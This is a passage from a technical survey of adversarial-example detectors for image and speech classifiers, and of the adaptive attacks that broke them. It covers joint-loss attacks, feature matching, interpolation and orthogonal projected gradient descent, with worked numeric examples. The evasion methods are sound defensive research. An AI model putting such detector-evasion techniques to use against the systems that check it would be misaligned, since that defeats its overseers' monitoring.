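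The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and every attack had to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it nearly always finds an adversarial example. The useful measure is therefore the size of the change it needs, which Carlini and Wagner report as mean distortion, the average ℓ2 distance from the original image. Without a detector, mean distortion was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.169 changes each number by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. A detector can make the required distortion several times larger and the change will still be invisible.

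The detectors fall into four groups by what they inspect:

- Three use a network trained to recognise attacks.
- Three use principal components, which separate the directions in which ordinary images vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary.
- Two compare distributions. One is a statistical test on batches of images, and the other is kernel density estimation, covered earlier.
- Two add randomness to the network or blur the image.

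### Training a network to recognise attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class, so a digit classifier had eleven outputs instead of ten. They trained a network on ordinary images, attacked the training images, labelled the results "adversarial" and trained a new network on both sets. On MNIST, a network trained on one-step attacks caught 99.9% of them at a budget of 0.28 and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of ordinary digits. A network trained on JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of pixels by a lot, caught 84% of JSMA images, but one trained only on one-step attacks caught 9.6% of them.

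*Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017) showed that a separate network can do the same job. Its detector classified images as clean or adversarial with more than 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it was very sensitive to the size of the change. After training on one-step CIFAR-10 attacks with a budget of 0.03, it caught 99.97% of attacks of that size but only 0.3% of attacks with a budget of 0.01.

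Gong and colleagues tried to evade the detector by taking images that already fooled the classifier and altering them again, this time using the detector's gradient. The detector still flagged every image, and they concluded that disguising an adversarial image is difficult.

Carlini and Wagner retrained both detectors on images from their own, stronger attack. On MNIST, the extra-class network then caught 98.5% of new attacks by an unaware attacker, and labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly. The separate network caught 98%. Both did badly on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of ordinary images. (Carlini and Wagner say that neither defence claims robustness on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues had reported their 99% there too, against weaker attacks.)

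An attacker with full access to the extra-class network can use an existing attack. Because "adversarial" is just one of the network's eleven outputs, the attack only has to make the target digit's logit the highest. The network then classifies the image as that digit and doesn't flag it as adversarial. This worked on every image, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

### Joining the classifier and the detector

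When the detector is a separate network, the attacker has two networks to fool. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function, G, that behaves like a classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. Write Z_F(x)ᵢ for the classifier's logit for class i, and Z_D(x) for the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. With N ordinary classes,

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

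G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · M, where M is the largest of the classifier's logits

The extra logit exceeds M by exactly Z_D · M. If M is positive, the extra class therefore wins whenever the detector flags the image, and otherwise G gives the same label as the classifier. (If M were negative the rule would reverse, a case that Carlini and Wagner don't discuss.)

The invented cat photograph from the first section has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck. Suppose the detector's logit is −2. The extra logit is then (−2 + 1) × 4 = −4. The attack's target class is dog, so its loss is the highest competing logit minus the dog logit, or 4 − 3 = 1.

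After some steps, the logits are 2.4, 2.8 and 0.4, so the classifier wrongly outputs dog. But the detector flags the input, with a logit of 0.5. The extra logit is 1.5 × 2.8 = 4.2, so the loss is 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4 and the attack continues. Suppose further changes lower the detector's logit to −0.2 without changing the classifier's logits. The extra logit falls to 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24, below the dog logit. The largest competing logit is now cat's, at 2.4, so the loss is 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4. Because the loss is negative, the attack has succeeded against both networks.

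If the attack used the detector's probability, 1/(1 + exp(−Z_D)), instead of its logit, Z_D, the effect of lowering the logit by 1 would depend heavily on its starting value. Lowering the logit from 10 to 9 cuts the probability by about 0.00008, while lowering it from 1 to 0 cuts it by 0.23, roughly 3,000 times as much. If c, the attack's weight on its loss, were large enough for the attack to make progress at a logit of 10, distance would have almost no influence at a logit of 1. With logits, both steps lower the extra logit by M if M stays fixed, so one value of c can work throughout.

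The joint attack succeeded against the separate detector on every MNIST image, with a mean distortion of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the two detectors needed less than 5% more distortion than attacks on an unprotected network. The robustness that Gong and colleagues measured apparently came from the weakness of their attack.

### A detector inside the classifier

The third detector in this group uses the classifier's activations instead of the pixels. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained the small network on ordinary and attacked images. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

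Metzen and colleagues then attacked the classifier and detector together, which most designers at the time did not do. Each step of the attack moves the pixels in a weighted mix of two directions, one that fools the classifier (weight 1 − σ) and one that fools the detector (weight σ). With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%, even though no colour value could change by more than 1 on the 0–255 scale. After they retrained the detector against this attack, its accuracy was above 70% for every σ they tried.

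Carlini and Wagner seem to have tested only the version without that retraining. Their copy caught 99% of one-step and JSMA attacks but was hard to train against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The best version they managed caught 81% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images, even before any attacker had tried to evade it.

The joint attack then beat the detector completely. Mean distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but if spread evenly across the image, the larger distortion would still change each pixel value by only about one step on the 0–255 scale. Carlini and Wagner found second networks the least effective of the approaches they tested. This didn't surprise them, since a neural network detector has the same weakness as the classifier it protects.

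Researchers still use such networks where nobody is trying to evade them. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a particle physics paper, trained one on simulated collision events and altered copies of them, then ran it on real collisions recorded in 2012. At strict thresholds, the network passed around 80% of the clean events. It also flagged some real, unaltered events as adversarial, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the data.

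### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes an image with new coordinates, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Suppose two neighbouring pixels nearly always have almost the same value. The first component is their shared brightness, which varies a lot, and the second is the difference between them, typically about 0.01. If an attack raises one pixel by 0.03 and lowers the other by 0.03, their shared brightness doesn't change, but two pixels that were equal now differ by 0.06, six times the typical amount.

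Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this idea. The detector divides each coordinate by its usual spread and flags an image if the last coordinates vary too much. Against a many-step attack, its AUC was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. For one-step attacks on MNIST, every attacked image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

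Carlini and Wagner traced this suspiciously large number to the blank borders of MNIST images. Each digit sits in the middle of its grid, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel had used the components from the 700th onwards, so most of their score measured the border. An attack that turns those pixels even slightly grey produces an enormous score, because the detector divides by a number close to zero.

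CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and on them Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary images and images produced by their own attack. The 92.8% must therefore depend a good deal on the attack that Hendrycks and Gimpel used.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to evade their detector by adding a penalty that kept the score within one standard deviation of the clean average. Their search found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner used a simpler attack on MNIST that changed only the first k components. The later components stay exactly as they were in the original image, so a detector that uses only those cannot distinguish the two images.

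That might have made the attack much harder, if adversarial examples depend on the late components. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) hoped for something similar in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. Their defence trains the classifier on only the first K components, so changes to the rest have no effect, but it doesn't flag any inputs. They reported that even attackers who knew about the defence needed changes up to five times as large, though they said it did not solve the problem.

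Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such MNIST classifiers, with K from 9 to 784. The one with 25 components was the hardest to attack, and fooling it took nearly three times the distortion needed for the one with all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, because PCA discards the image layout that a convolutional network relies on. Almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to attack.

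To separate the two effects, Carlini and Wagner also tried a variant that reduces the image to K components, converts the result back into an image and passes it to a convolutional network. This variant was no more robust than the same kind of network without the reduction. So attackers don't need the late components, and they concluded that the detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel fails for the same reason.

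Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, moved the analysis to the network's inner layers. Their first detector used the last principal components of one layer and was more than 99% accurate, but they dropped it when they realised that an attacker could easily erase the traces it relied on. Their final detector collects several statistics at each convolutional layer, including PCA coefficients, extremes and quartiles, and feeds them to a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 83% with one network and 91% with another. They expected it to resist gradient attacks because these statistics aren't smooth functions of the image.

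The detector, a chain of classifiers, failed even against an attacker unaware of it. The first classifier detected 62% of attacks on MNIST with a false-positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a false-positive rate of 40%. Carlini and Wagner report false-positive rates for the whole chain of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

Those last two figures probably misrepresent the original design. Carlini and Wagner describe a chain that rejects an image if any stage flags it, but the chain Li and Li describe rejects an image only if every stage flags it. With three independent stages that each flag 40% of ordinary images, Carlini and Wagner's rule rejects 78% of them and Li and Li's rejects 6%. But if each stage catches 56% of attacks, Li and Li's rule catches only 18%. The detector looks poor under either rule, and the weak first stage is more reliable evidence of this than the two figures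 for the full chain.

### Testing a batch of images

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whether a batch of images comes from the same source as a batch of ordinary ones. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap, across many smooth functions, between a function's average on one batch and its average on the other. If one function averages 0.6 on the first batch and 0.4 on the second, and no other function has a bigger gap, the discrepancy is 0.2.

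To check whether a gap of 0.2 is large, the test pools the images, splits them at random into two new batches, and recomputes the gap. It repeats the random split thousands of times. If only 2% of the splits produce a gap of 0.2 or more, the two original batches probably differ.

On MNIST, 50 one-step adversarial images or 100 JSMA images were enough for reliable detection. But the test can't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and Grosse and colleagues found that it became less sensitive when the attacker mixed a few adversarial images with many ordinary ones.

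Grosse and colleagues argued that attacked images must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. Even if that is right, a defender still doesn't know how many images the test will need to detect the difference. Carlini and Wagner ran the test on images from their own attack, which they had not adapted to evade it. The test detected no difference in batches of 100 on MNIST, or in a batch of 10,000 on CIFAR-10, the entire test set. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote to their paper accepting that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, but noting that these attacks take more computation.

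### Dropout randomisation

The uncertainty measure that Feinman and colleagues combined with kernel density also works as a detector by itself. It runs the network several times with dropout, which randomly switches off units and is normally used only in training. They expected the network to give much the same answer in every run for a natural image and varying answers for an adversarial one.

If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from one random run, the uncertainty over L runs is

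U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ F_r(x)‖²

Suppose there are two classes and two runs. If both runs give (0.9, 0.1), each squared length is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, the average list is also (0.9, 0.1), and U = 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. If the second run gives (0.1, 0.9) instead, each squared length is still 0.82, but the average list is (0.5, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.5, so U = 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a threshold τ.

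The original results already suggested that uncertainty could miss some attacks. When a many-step attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, 83% of the attacked images had higher uncertainty than their originals, but only 4% did when the attack continued well past that point.

Carlini and Wagner found that, with 30 runs and τ = 0.02, the detector caught 96% of one-step and JSMA attacks on MNIST, with fewer than 1% false positives. It caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner attacks made without knowledge of the detector on MNIST, and 95% on CIFAR-10, where most other detectors had performed poorly.

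Their first attack with full access reused the joint function, with U(x) − τ in place of the detector's logit. The detector still caught 60% of the images because U is computed from probabilities. Like the gradient of the detector's probability in the earlier example, U's gradient varies so much that no single c suits the whole search.

They therefore stopped trying to lower U directly. If every random version of the network gives the target label with confidence, U will be small anyway. They drew K fixed networks, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of the usual losses:

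ℓ′(x′) = Σ ℓ_{Z_j}(x′), summed over the K networks

Here ℓ_{Z_j} is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss computed from the logits of network j. Suppose three sampled networks have losses of 1.2, 0 and 0.5. The second already gives the target label, but the total is 1.7, so the attack continues until the other two also give it. If the attack uses enough sampled networks, a newly sampled one will very probably give the target label too.

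This attack succeeded 98% of the time but needed more distortion. On MNIST, the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice. (Carlini and Wagner call this the largest increase, although they report 3.81 for kernel density on MNIST.) On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1.

A distortion of 1.1 is still invisible to a person, but it is more than twice the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later set for CIFAR-10. A test with that budget would have counted many of these attacks as failures. A better attack might have needed less distortion, but this was still by far the best result on CIFAR-10 among the ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one they hadn't completely broken, and they considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

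### Blurring

Li and Li also found that a slight blur often undoes an attack. They replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before classifying the image. With the blur, the network's top five guesses included the right label for 73% of attacked ImageNet pictures, up from almost zero, compared with 86.5% for the untouched originals. They called the experiment overly simplistic and suggested blurring as a way to recover the label after detecting an attack.

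Blurring also removed 80% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. An attacker who didn't know about the blurring could still get past it by making the network more confident in the wrong label, which took about three times the distortion.

But a blur is a fixed averaging step, equivalent to one more convolutional layer at the front of the network. An attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through the blur and the network together. When Carlini and Wagner did this, their attack needed no more distortion than it did against the unprotected network. The blur shrinks a one-pixel change to a ninth of its size but leaves a smooth change across a patch almost intact. Following the gradient leads the attack to changes that survive the blur.

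### Attacking a copy

All the successful attacks so far used the detector's own parameters. Carlini and Wagner tested whether keeping those parameters secret helps. They split the training data in half. The defender trained a protected network on one half, and the attacker trained a substitute of the same design on the other. The attacker then made adversarial examples for the substitute and sent them to the defender's network.

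These transferred attacks succeeded 98% of the time against both an unprotected MNIST network and the extra-class detector, with mean distortions of 5.1 and 5.3 respectively. Hiding the parameters does force the attacker to use more distortion, since 5.1 is about two and a half times the 2.05 needed with full access. But nearly all of that increase occurs even without the detector, which adds only 4%.

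Grosse and colleagues had run a similar test and reached the opposite conclusion. At most 6.7% of the JSMA images made on a substitute network fooled their protected MNIST network, even though the attacker had the defender's exact training data. The attacker in the 2017 study had less information but used a better attack.

Attacks on the detector by Metzen and colleagues transferred too. In this test the attacker had the real classifier and needed a substitute only for the detector. Barely successful adversarial examples got past the real detector 84% of the time. More confident ones did so 98% of the time, at the cost of 28% more distortion. (The paper labels these as MNIST results, although it describes the detector as one for CIFAR-10, so the label may be a mistake.)

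For dropout on MNIST, 90% of attacks transferred, and increasing the distortion by a further 15%, to 4.23, raised that to 98%. The attack on dropout has to work on random versions of the network that the attacker hasn't seen, which is much like attacking a network whose parameters are secret. Carlini and Wagner therefore saw the small increase in distortion as a point in the defence's favour, because dropout had made an attack with full access nearly as hard as an attack without that access.

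Transfer also undermines Hendrycks and Gimpel's suggestion to combine several weak detectors. They argued that an attacker can fool any single narrow measure, but might have to distort the image visibly to fool many at once. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three combined defences, one of them a collection of unrelated recent detectors, and an adaptive attack fooled all three with low distortion. Adversarial examples transferred across the individual detectors, so each added detector gave much less protection than it would have if the detectors made independent mistakes.

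### Recommendations for testing detectors

Carlini and Wagner wrote advice for designers and noted that most of the papers they had studied followed none of it. They recommend testing against a strong many-step attack. The one-step method and JSMA are fine as a first check, but most defences that detect them fail against stronger attacks. Designers should then attack the detector with full knowledge of it, by writing a smooth function that is smallest when the image fools the classifier and the detector classifies it as natural, and minimising that function with a strong attack. One attempt isn't enough, because the first function tried against the dropout detector made it look far better than it was.

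They also want both error rates reported, preferably as the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Accuracy alone is ambiguous. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but flags 80% of ordinary images. They recommend that designers release their code and test on more than MNIST, given how its blank borders affected earlier results.

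The study concludes more broadly that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones. Some attacks produce images with unusual late components, low density or unstable predictions, but a different attack can produce images without these features. Breaking ten detectors doesn't prove that no such property exists, and Carlini and Wagner claim only that nobody had found one.

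## Matching features and handling conflicting gradients

Designers soon began attacking their own detectors. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke all thirteen defences they examined, including five that could detect or reject adversarial inputs, without using any new techniques. Often the designers' own attacks had optimised the wrong objective.

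### Consistent losses

A gradient attack searches for an input with a high loss. It can fail because the search gets stuck before the loss is high, or because the loss is a poor measure of success, so that even the input with the highest loss doesn't fool the system. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack.

Suppose an attack has to fool a classifier and a detector, and gives each image two margins. The classifier margin is positive when the wrong label wins, and the detector margin is positive when the detector lets the image through. Image A has margins of −0.5 and 6, and image B has margins of 0.2 and 0.3. Only B is a successful attack, since A still has its correct label. But if the attack maximises the sum of the margins, A scores 5.5 and B scores 0.5, so even a perfect optimiser would choose A. Maximising the smaller of the two margins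 would be consistent, because that number is positive only when the image fools both networks. (The joint function of 2017 has the same property.)

Losses used in practice have failed in a similar way. In the designers' test of asymmetrical adversarial training (covered in the next section), an attack could increase the loss by raising every class's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged.

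An attack can sometimes succeed with an inconsistent loss. One of the thirteen defences takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two of them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, knowing that this was inconsistent, and still cut the defence's accuracy to 1.5%.

### Comparing logits with and without noise

*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 paper by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and watches the logits. They assumed that noise barely affects an ordinary image's logits but changes an adversarial image's logits a lot. If y is the predicted class and i is any other class, the detector computes

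sᵢ(x) = [z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ] − average over δ of [z(x + δ)_y − z(x + δ)ᵢ]

where z gives the logits and δ is the noise. The first bracket is the predicted class's lead over class i, and the average is its lead once noise is added. The detector flags the image if the lead shrinks by more than a threshold for any i.

The following invented numbers show what different attacks do to this score. Every image has the label "dog", and the threshold is 2.

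| Image | Lead over cat | Average lead with noise | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dog | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat, attack stopped once the label changed | 0.2 | −3 | 3.2 |
| Cat, PGD | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Cat, PGD averaged over noise | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Cat, logits matched to the dog's | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Cat, logits matched and averaged over noise | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image next to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label back. PGD instead keeps increasing the network's confidence in the wrong label, so that label's lead over the others becomes abnormally large and can fall further under noise. PGD's usual loss is inconsistent against this detector, because past a certain point a higher loss makes the image easier to detect.

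Roth and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that ran PGD with the gradient averaged over many random draws of the noise, a standard method for attacking randomised defences called expectation over transformation. This makes the wrong label hold up better under noise but does not correct the excessive lead, and the attack's success rate stayed low. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

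Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits look ordinary. They took a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

If x_t is a dog with logits of 1 for cat, 7 for dog and 0 for truck, the attacker tries to give the cat photograph the same three logits. If this works, the network labels the photograph "dog" as confidently as it labels the real dog. This is feature matching, which Papernot and McDaniel had used against their own detector with only partial success. They were matching a whole layer of activations, whereas an attacker on a CIFAR-10 network has to match only ten logits and can adjust 3,072 pixel values to do so.

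The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A more elaborate version of the detector, which uses ten sources of noise and thousands of noisy copies of each image, caught only 10%. With more checks, each check has to be more lenient to keep the same false-positive rate.

The detector still caught some attacked images because matching z(x′) doesn't control the logits of the noisy copies. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the matching loss over the noise too, and the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector flagged ordinary images. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

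The failed test and the successful attack both used expectation over transformation, so the difference in outcome came from the objective. Feature matching should also work against many other detectors, because any statistic that depends only on the matched features will have the same value as for a real image. It may not work on every classifier, though. Adversarial training makes it hard to match another class's logits, so Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack to fail if the same detector were used with an adversarially trained network, but they did not test this.

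### A generative classifier

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's 2019 defence is much more complicated. For each possible label, one network uses the image to set the parameters of a distribution from which random codes are drawn, and two more networks try to reconstruct the image and the label from each code. The label's score combines four terms, including the two reconstruction errors. A detector then rejects the image if the class probabilities are too far from the average for training images of the predicted class.

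Ordinary attacks seemed to fail badly against it, and didn't reduce its accuracy to zero on MNIST even with a budget of 0.5. This was a sign that the attacks weren't working, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can read.

Tramèr and colleagues tried simple random changes, and after a few thousand attempts per image, MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. The attack worked because the classifier drew ten random codes per label, which made its scores vary so much that it mislabelled an untouched test image 5–10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

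They also looked for more reliable attacks. Of the four terms in the score, only the label reconstruction error differed much between labels. Running PGD on that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack did not account for the detector, yet the detector flagged only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

To fool the detector as well, Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise its score directly, which was slow and didn't work. Matching the reconstructed labels to those of a clean image from another class succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. They then found an easier target in the CIFAR-10 version, which takes its input from an inner layer of an ordinary pretrained network instead of directly from the pixels. Matching the features at that layer to those of a real image from another class gives the rest of the defence nearly the same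 input as the real image would. This attack succeeded every time, and it didn't need to deal with the codes, the four terms or the detector.

The MNIST version works from pixels, so it has no such layer to match. Each attack on it succeeded with a probability of about 90%, roughly as often as the classifier labels clean digits correctly. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random codes, which didn't change the classifier's accuracy, their attack succeeded on every digit.

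### Speech and the first half of a sentence

The same study includes one defence for audio. An attacker can alter a recording slightly so that a speech recognition system transcribes it as a sentence of the attacker's choosing. A 2019 detector by Yang and colleagues transcribes the recording twice, once in full and once using only an initial part, such as the first half. It flags the recording if the shorter transcript differs too much from the beginning of the full one. An attack optimised on the whole recording may fail when the system processes only part of it.

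Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have tried. It minimised the error on the full recording and on its first part at the same time. But it didn't always succeed, even with no limit on how far it could change the recording. As with the unlimited attack on local intrinsic dimensionality, this meant the search had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues hadn't released their attack code, so nobody could find the mistake.

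The version by Tramèr and colleagues depends on choosing the right target for the first half of the recording. Suppose the attacker wants "open the door", and the system currently writes "turn on the light" for the full recording and "turn o" for the first half. The attack uses the first six characters of the attacker's goal, "open t", as the target for the first half, so both parts of the loss push the recording towards compatible transcripts. If the target came from the current full transcript, one part of the loss would hold the first half at "turn o" while the other pulled the full recording towards "open the door".

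To evade a detector that cuts the recording at a random point, the researchers attacked cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% simultaneously, and found that this also worked for the points in between. The attack produced the chosen sentence and evaded the detector every time. The median change it needed rose from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 steps.

### Between the original and the attack

Hu and colleagues designed their 2019 detector so that an attacker would have to satisfy two conditions that seem to conflict. It accepts an image only if

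- random noise hardly changes the class probabilities, and
- a gradient attack can change the label within a set number of steps.

An earlier detector used only the noise condition, and attackers beat it by making the network assign very high confidence to the wrong label. The step condition blocks this attack because an image classified with very high confidence is far from the decision boundary, so changing its label takes many steps.

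The conditions are compatible, since otherwise the detector would reject ordinary images. An image can be close to the decision boundary and still rarely cross it under random noise, because the noise is spread over all directions, while an attack moves the image straight toward the boundary. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ at each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its total length is about 55σ, but it moves the image only about σ in any particular direction. If the boundary is flat and 3σ away, the noise pushes the image across it about once in 740 tries, but an attack could reach it with a change about one-eighteenth as long as the noise.

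Hu and colleagues wrote an adaptive loss with four terms, one for fooling the classifier, one for resisting noise and two for staying near the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once, and suspected that the classifier term dominated the others. They also found it odd that, at a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard loss and over 32% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, since the two usually differ by a few percentage points.

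The gap arose because the code used the raw gradient in PGD instead of the gradient's sign. The standard loss has a gradient near 1 when the network is undecided but 0.00001 or less when it is confident, so the attack hardly changed images that the network classified confidently. The detector used the same version of PGD for its own step count. Hu and colleagues said they had left out the sign on purpose, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with it.

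Their own attack avoids the four-part loss. It runs 100 steps of normal PGD to get a confident adversarial image x′, and then looks for a suitable image between it and the original:

x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x

At α = 1, x_α is the adversarial image x′, which resists noise but is too far from the boundary. As α falls, x_α moves back towards the original image and eventually becomes too sensitive to noise. Often, at some value in between, the label is still wrong and both conditions hold. Every x_α stays within the perturbation budget because its perturbation is a fraction of that in x′.

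At first, Tramèr and colleagues tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image, because each check involves running an attack, and it sometimes missed a value that a finer search would have found. A binary search was faster. Suppose the image at α = 0.5 resists noise but is too far from the boundary. The search now looks between 0 and 0.5 and tries 0.25. If that image is too sensitive to noise, the search tries 0.375, halfway between the two. It continues until both conditions hold, and if an image ever fails both, the attack starts again with a new x′. (The paper prints the two updates the wrong way round for its own definition of α.)

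The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to less than 1% on ImageNet. The detector flagged none of the attacked images on either dataset. A year later, Abusnaina and colleagues still compared their neighbourhood graph method with this detector.

### Wasted perturbation

Feature matching and interpolation both avoid combining a classifier's loss with a detector's. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for a better way to combine them. The usual method is to minimise

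L(x′) + λ·g(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the attacker's target label, g is the detector's score and λ sets the balance between them. The detector flags the image when g is above zero.

This sum has the same fault as the sum of margins at the start of this section. The attack can keep lowering g after the detector has stopped flagging the image, and use up the budget before the label changes. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. A good choice of λ can prevent it, but the right value differs from image to image and may change during the search, so in the worst case no single λ works throughout.

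At each step, the selective attack tries to lower either L or g, but not both, so it needs no λ. If the network doesn't yet give the target label, the attack works on L and ignores the detector. When the network does give the target label, the attack works on g and ignores the classifier.

But the classifier's and detector's gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. A step that fools the classifier then makes the image look more suspicious to the detector, the next step undoes the first, and the attack goes back and forth. The orthogonal attack deals with this by removing the part of each step that affects the other network.

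For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, and at the current point the gradient of L is a = (3, 1) and the gradient of g is b = (−2, 1). The classifier does not yet give the label the attacker wants, so the attack needs to lower L. A plain step of −0.1·a = (−0.3, −0.1) changes L by 3 × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.1) = −1. It also changes g by (−2) × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.1) = +0.5, so the image looks more suspicious to the detector.

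The orthogonal attack first subtracts from a its projection onto b, which is the part of a that lies along b:

a − (a·b / b·b)·b = (3, 1) − (−5/5)·(−2, 1) = (1, 2)

The step is now −0.1·(1, 2) = (−0.1, −0.2). It changes L by −0.5, half as much as before, and changes g by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. (The published formula has the projection's subscripts swapped. Here it would give (4.5, 1.5), which is just a longer version of a. The text makes clear that the step should be at right angles to the other gradient.)

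If the input were already classified as the target, the attack would instead subtract b's projection onto a from b. That gives (−0.5, 1.5), and a step of −0.1 times this vector lowers g by 0.25 without changing L.

The projection in effect picks a new λ at every step. The vector (1, 2) is a + b, the gradient of the usual sum with λ = 1. The vector (−0.5, 1.5) is half of a + 2b, which corresponds to λ = 2. So even at a single point, the λ the attack needs depends on which network it still has to fool.

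These calculations treat both networks as linear over each step, which is only roughly true. If the gradients are exactly opposite, the projection also removes the whole step, so the method can't make progress. With thousands of pixels, however, there is nearly always a direction that helps with one network and doesn't affect the other.

### Four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried the attacks on four detectors that nobody had fully broken before:

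- The honeypot defence (2020) plants weaknesses in the classifier on purpose. During training, small patterns of 3 × 3 squares become shortcuts to particular labels. An attack that follows the gradient tends to find these shortcuts, and the detector flags any image whose activations resemble the ones they produce. It had an AUC of 99.4% against the one-step attack.
- Dense-layer analysis (2020) trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's activations, much as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017.
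- The sensitivity inconsistency detector (2021) compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that first transforms the image. The idea is that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary changes the label.
- The steganalysis detector (2019) borrows from methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It records how often one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another, since an attack disturbs the usual pattern.

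The steganalysis detector rounds pixel differences to whole numbers, which gives no useful gradient, so the attack used a smooth approximation. Bryniarski and colleagues also replaced the detector's final stage with their own small neural network, so they didn't test the exact published system, but the result still shows that pixel statistics are a weak basis for detection. For the other three detectors, they used the original designers' code or models.

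The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and got past the detector. It lists the orthogonal attack's result first and the selective attack's second. Only the orthogonal attack was run on the steganalysis detector, because that detector handled only one image per second.

| Detector | Designers' result, budget 0.01 | 0.01, 5% false positives | 0.01, 50% false positives | 8/255, 5% false positives | 8/255, 50% false positives |
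| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% / 99.8% | 93% / 50.5% | 100% / 99.6% | 92% / 62.8% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% / 83% | 16.3% / 44.1% | 100% / 100% | 71.8% / 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% / 91.1% | 76.6% / 49.1% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

(For the honeypot at 50% false positives, the paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9%, which conflicts with its own table.)

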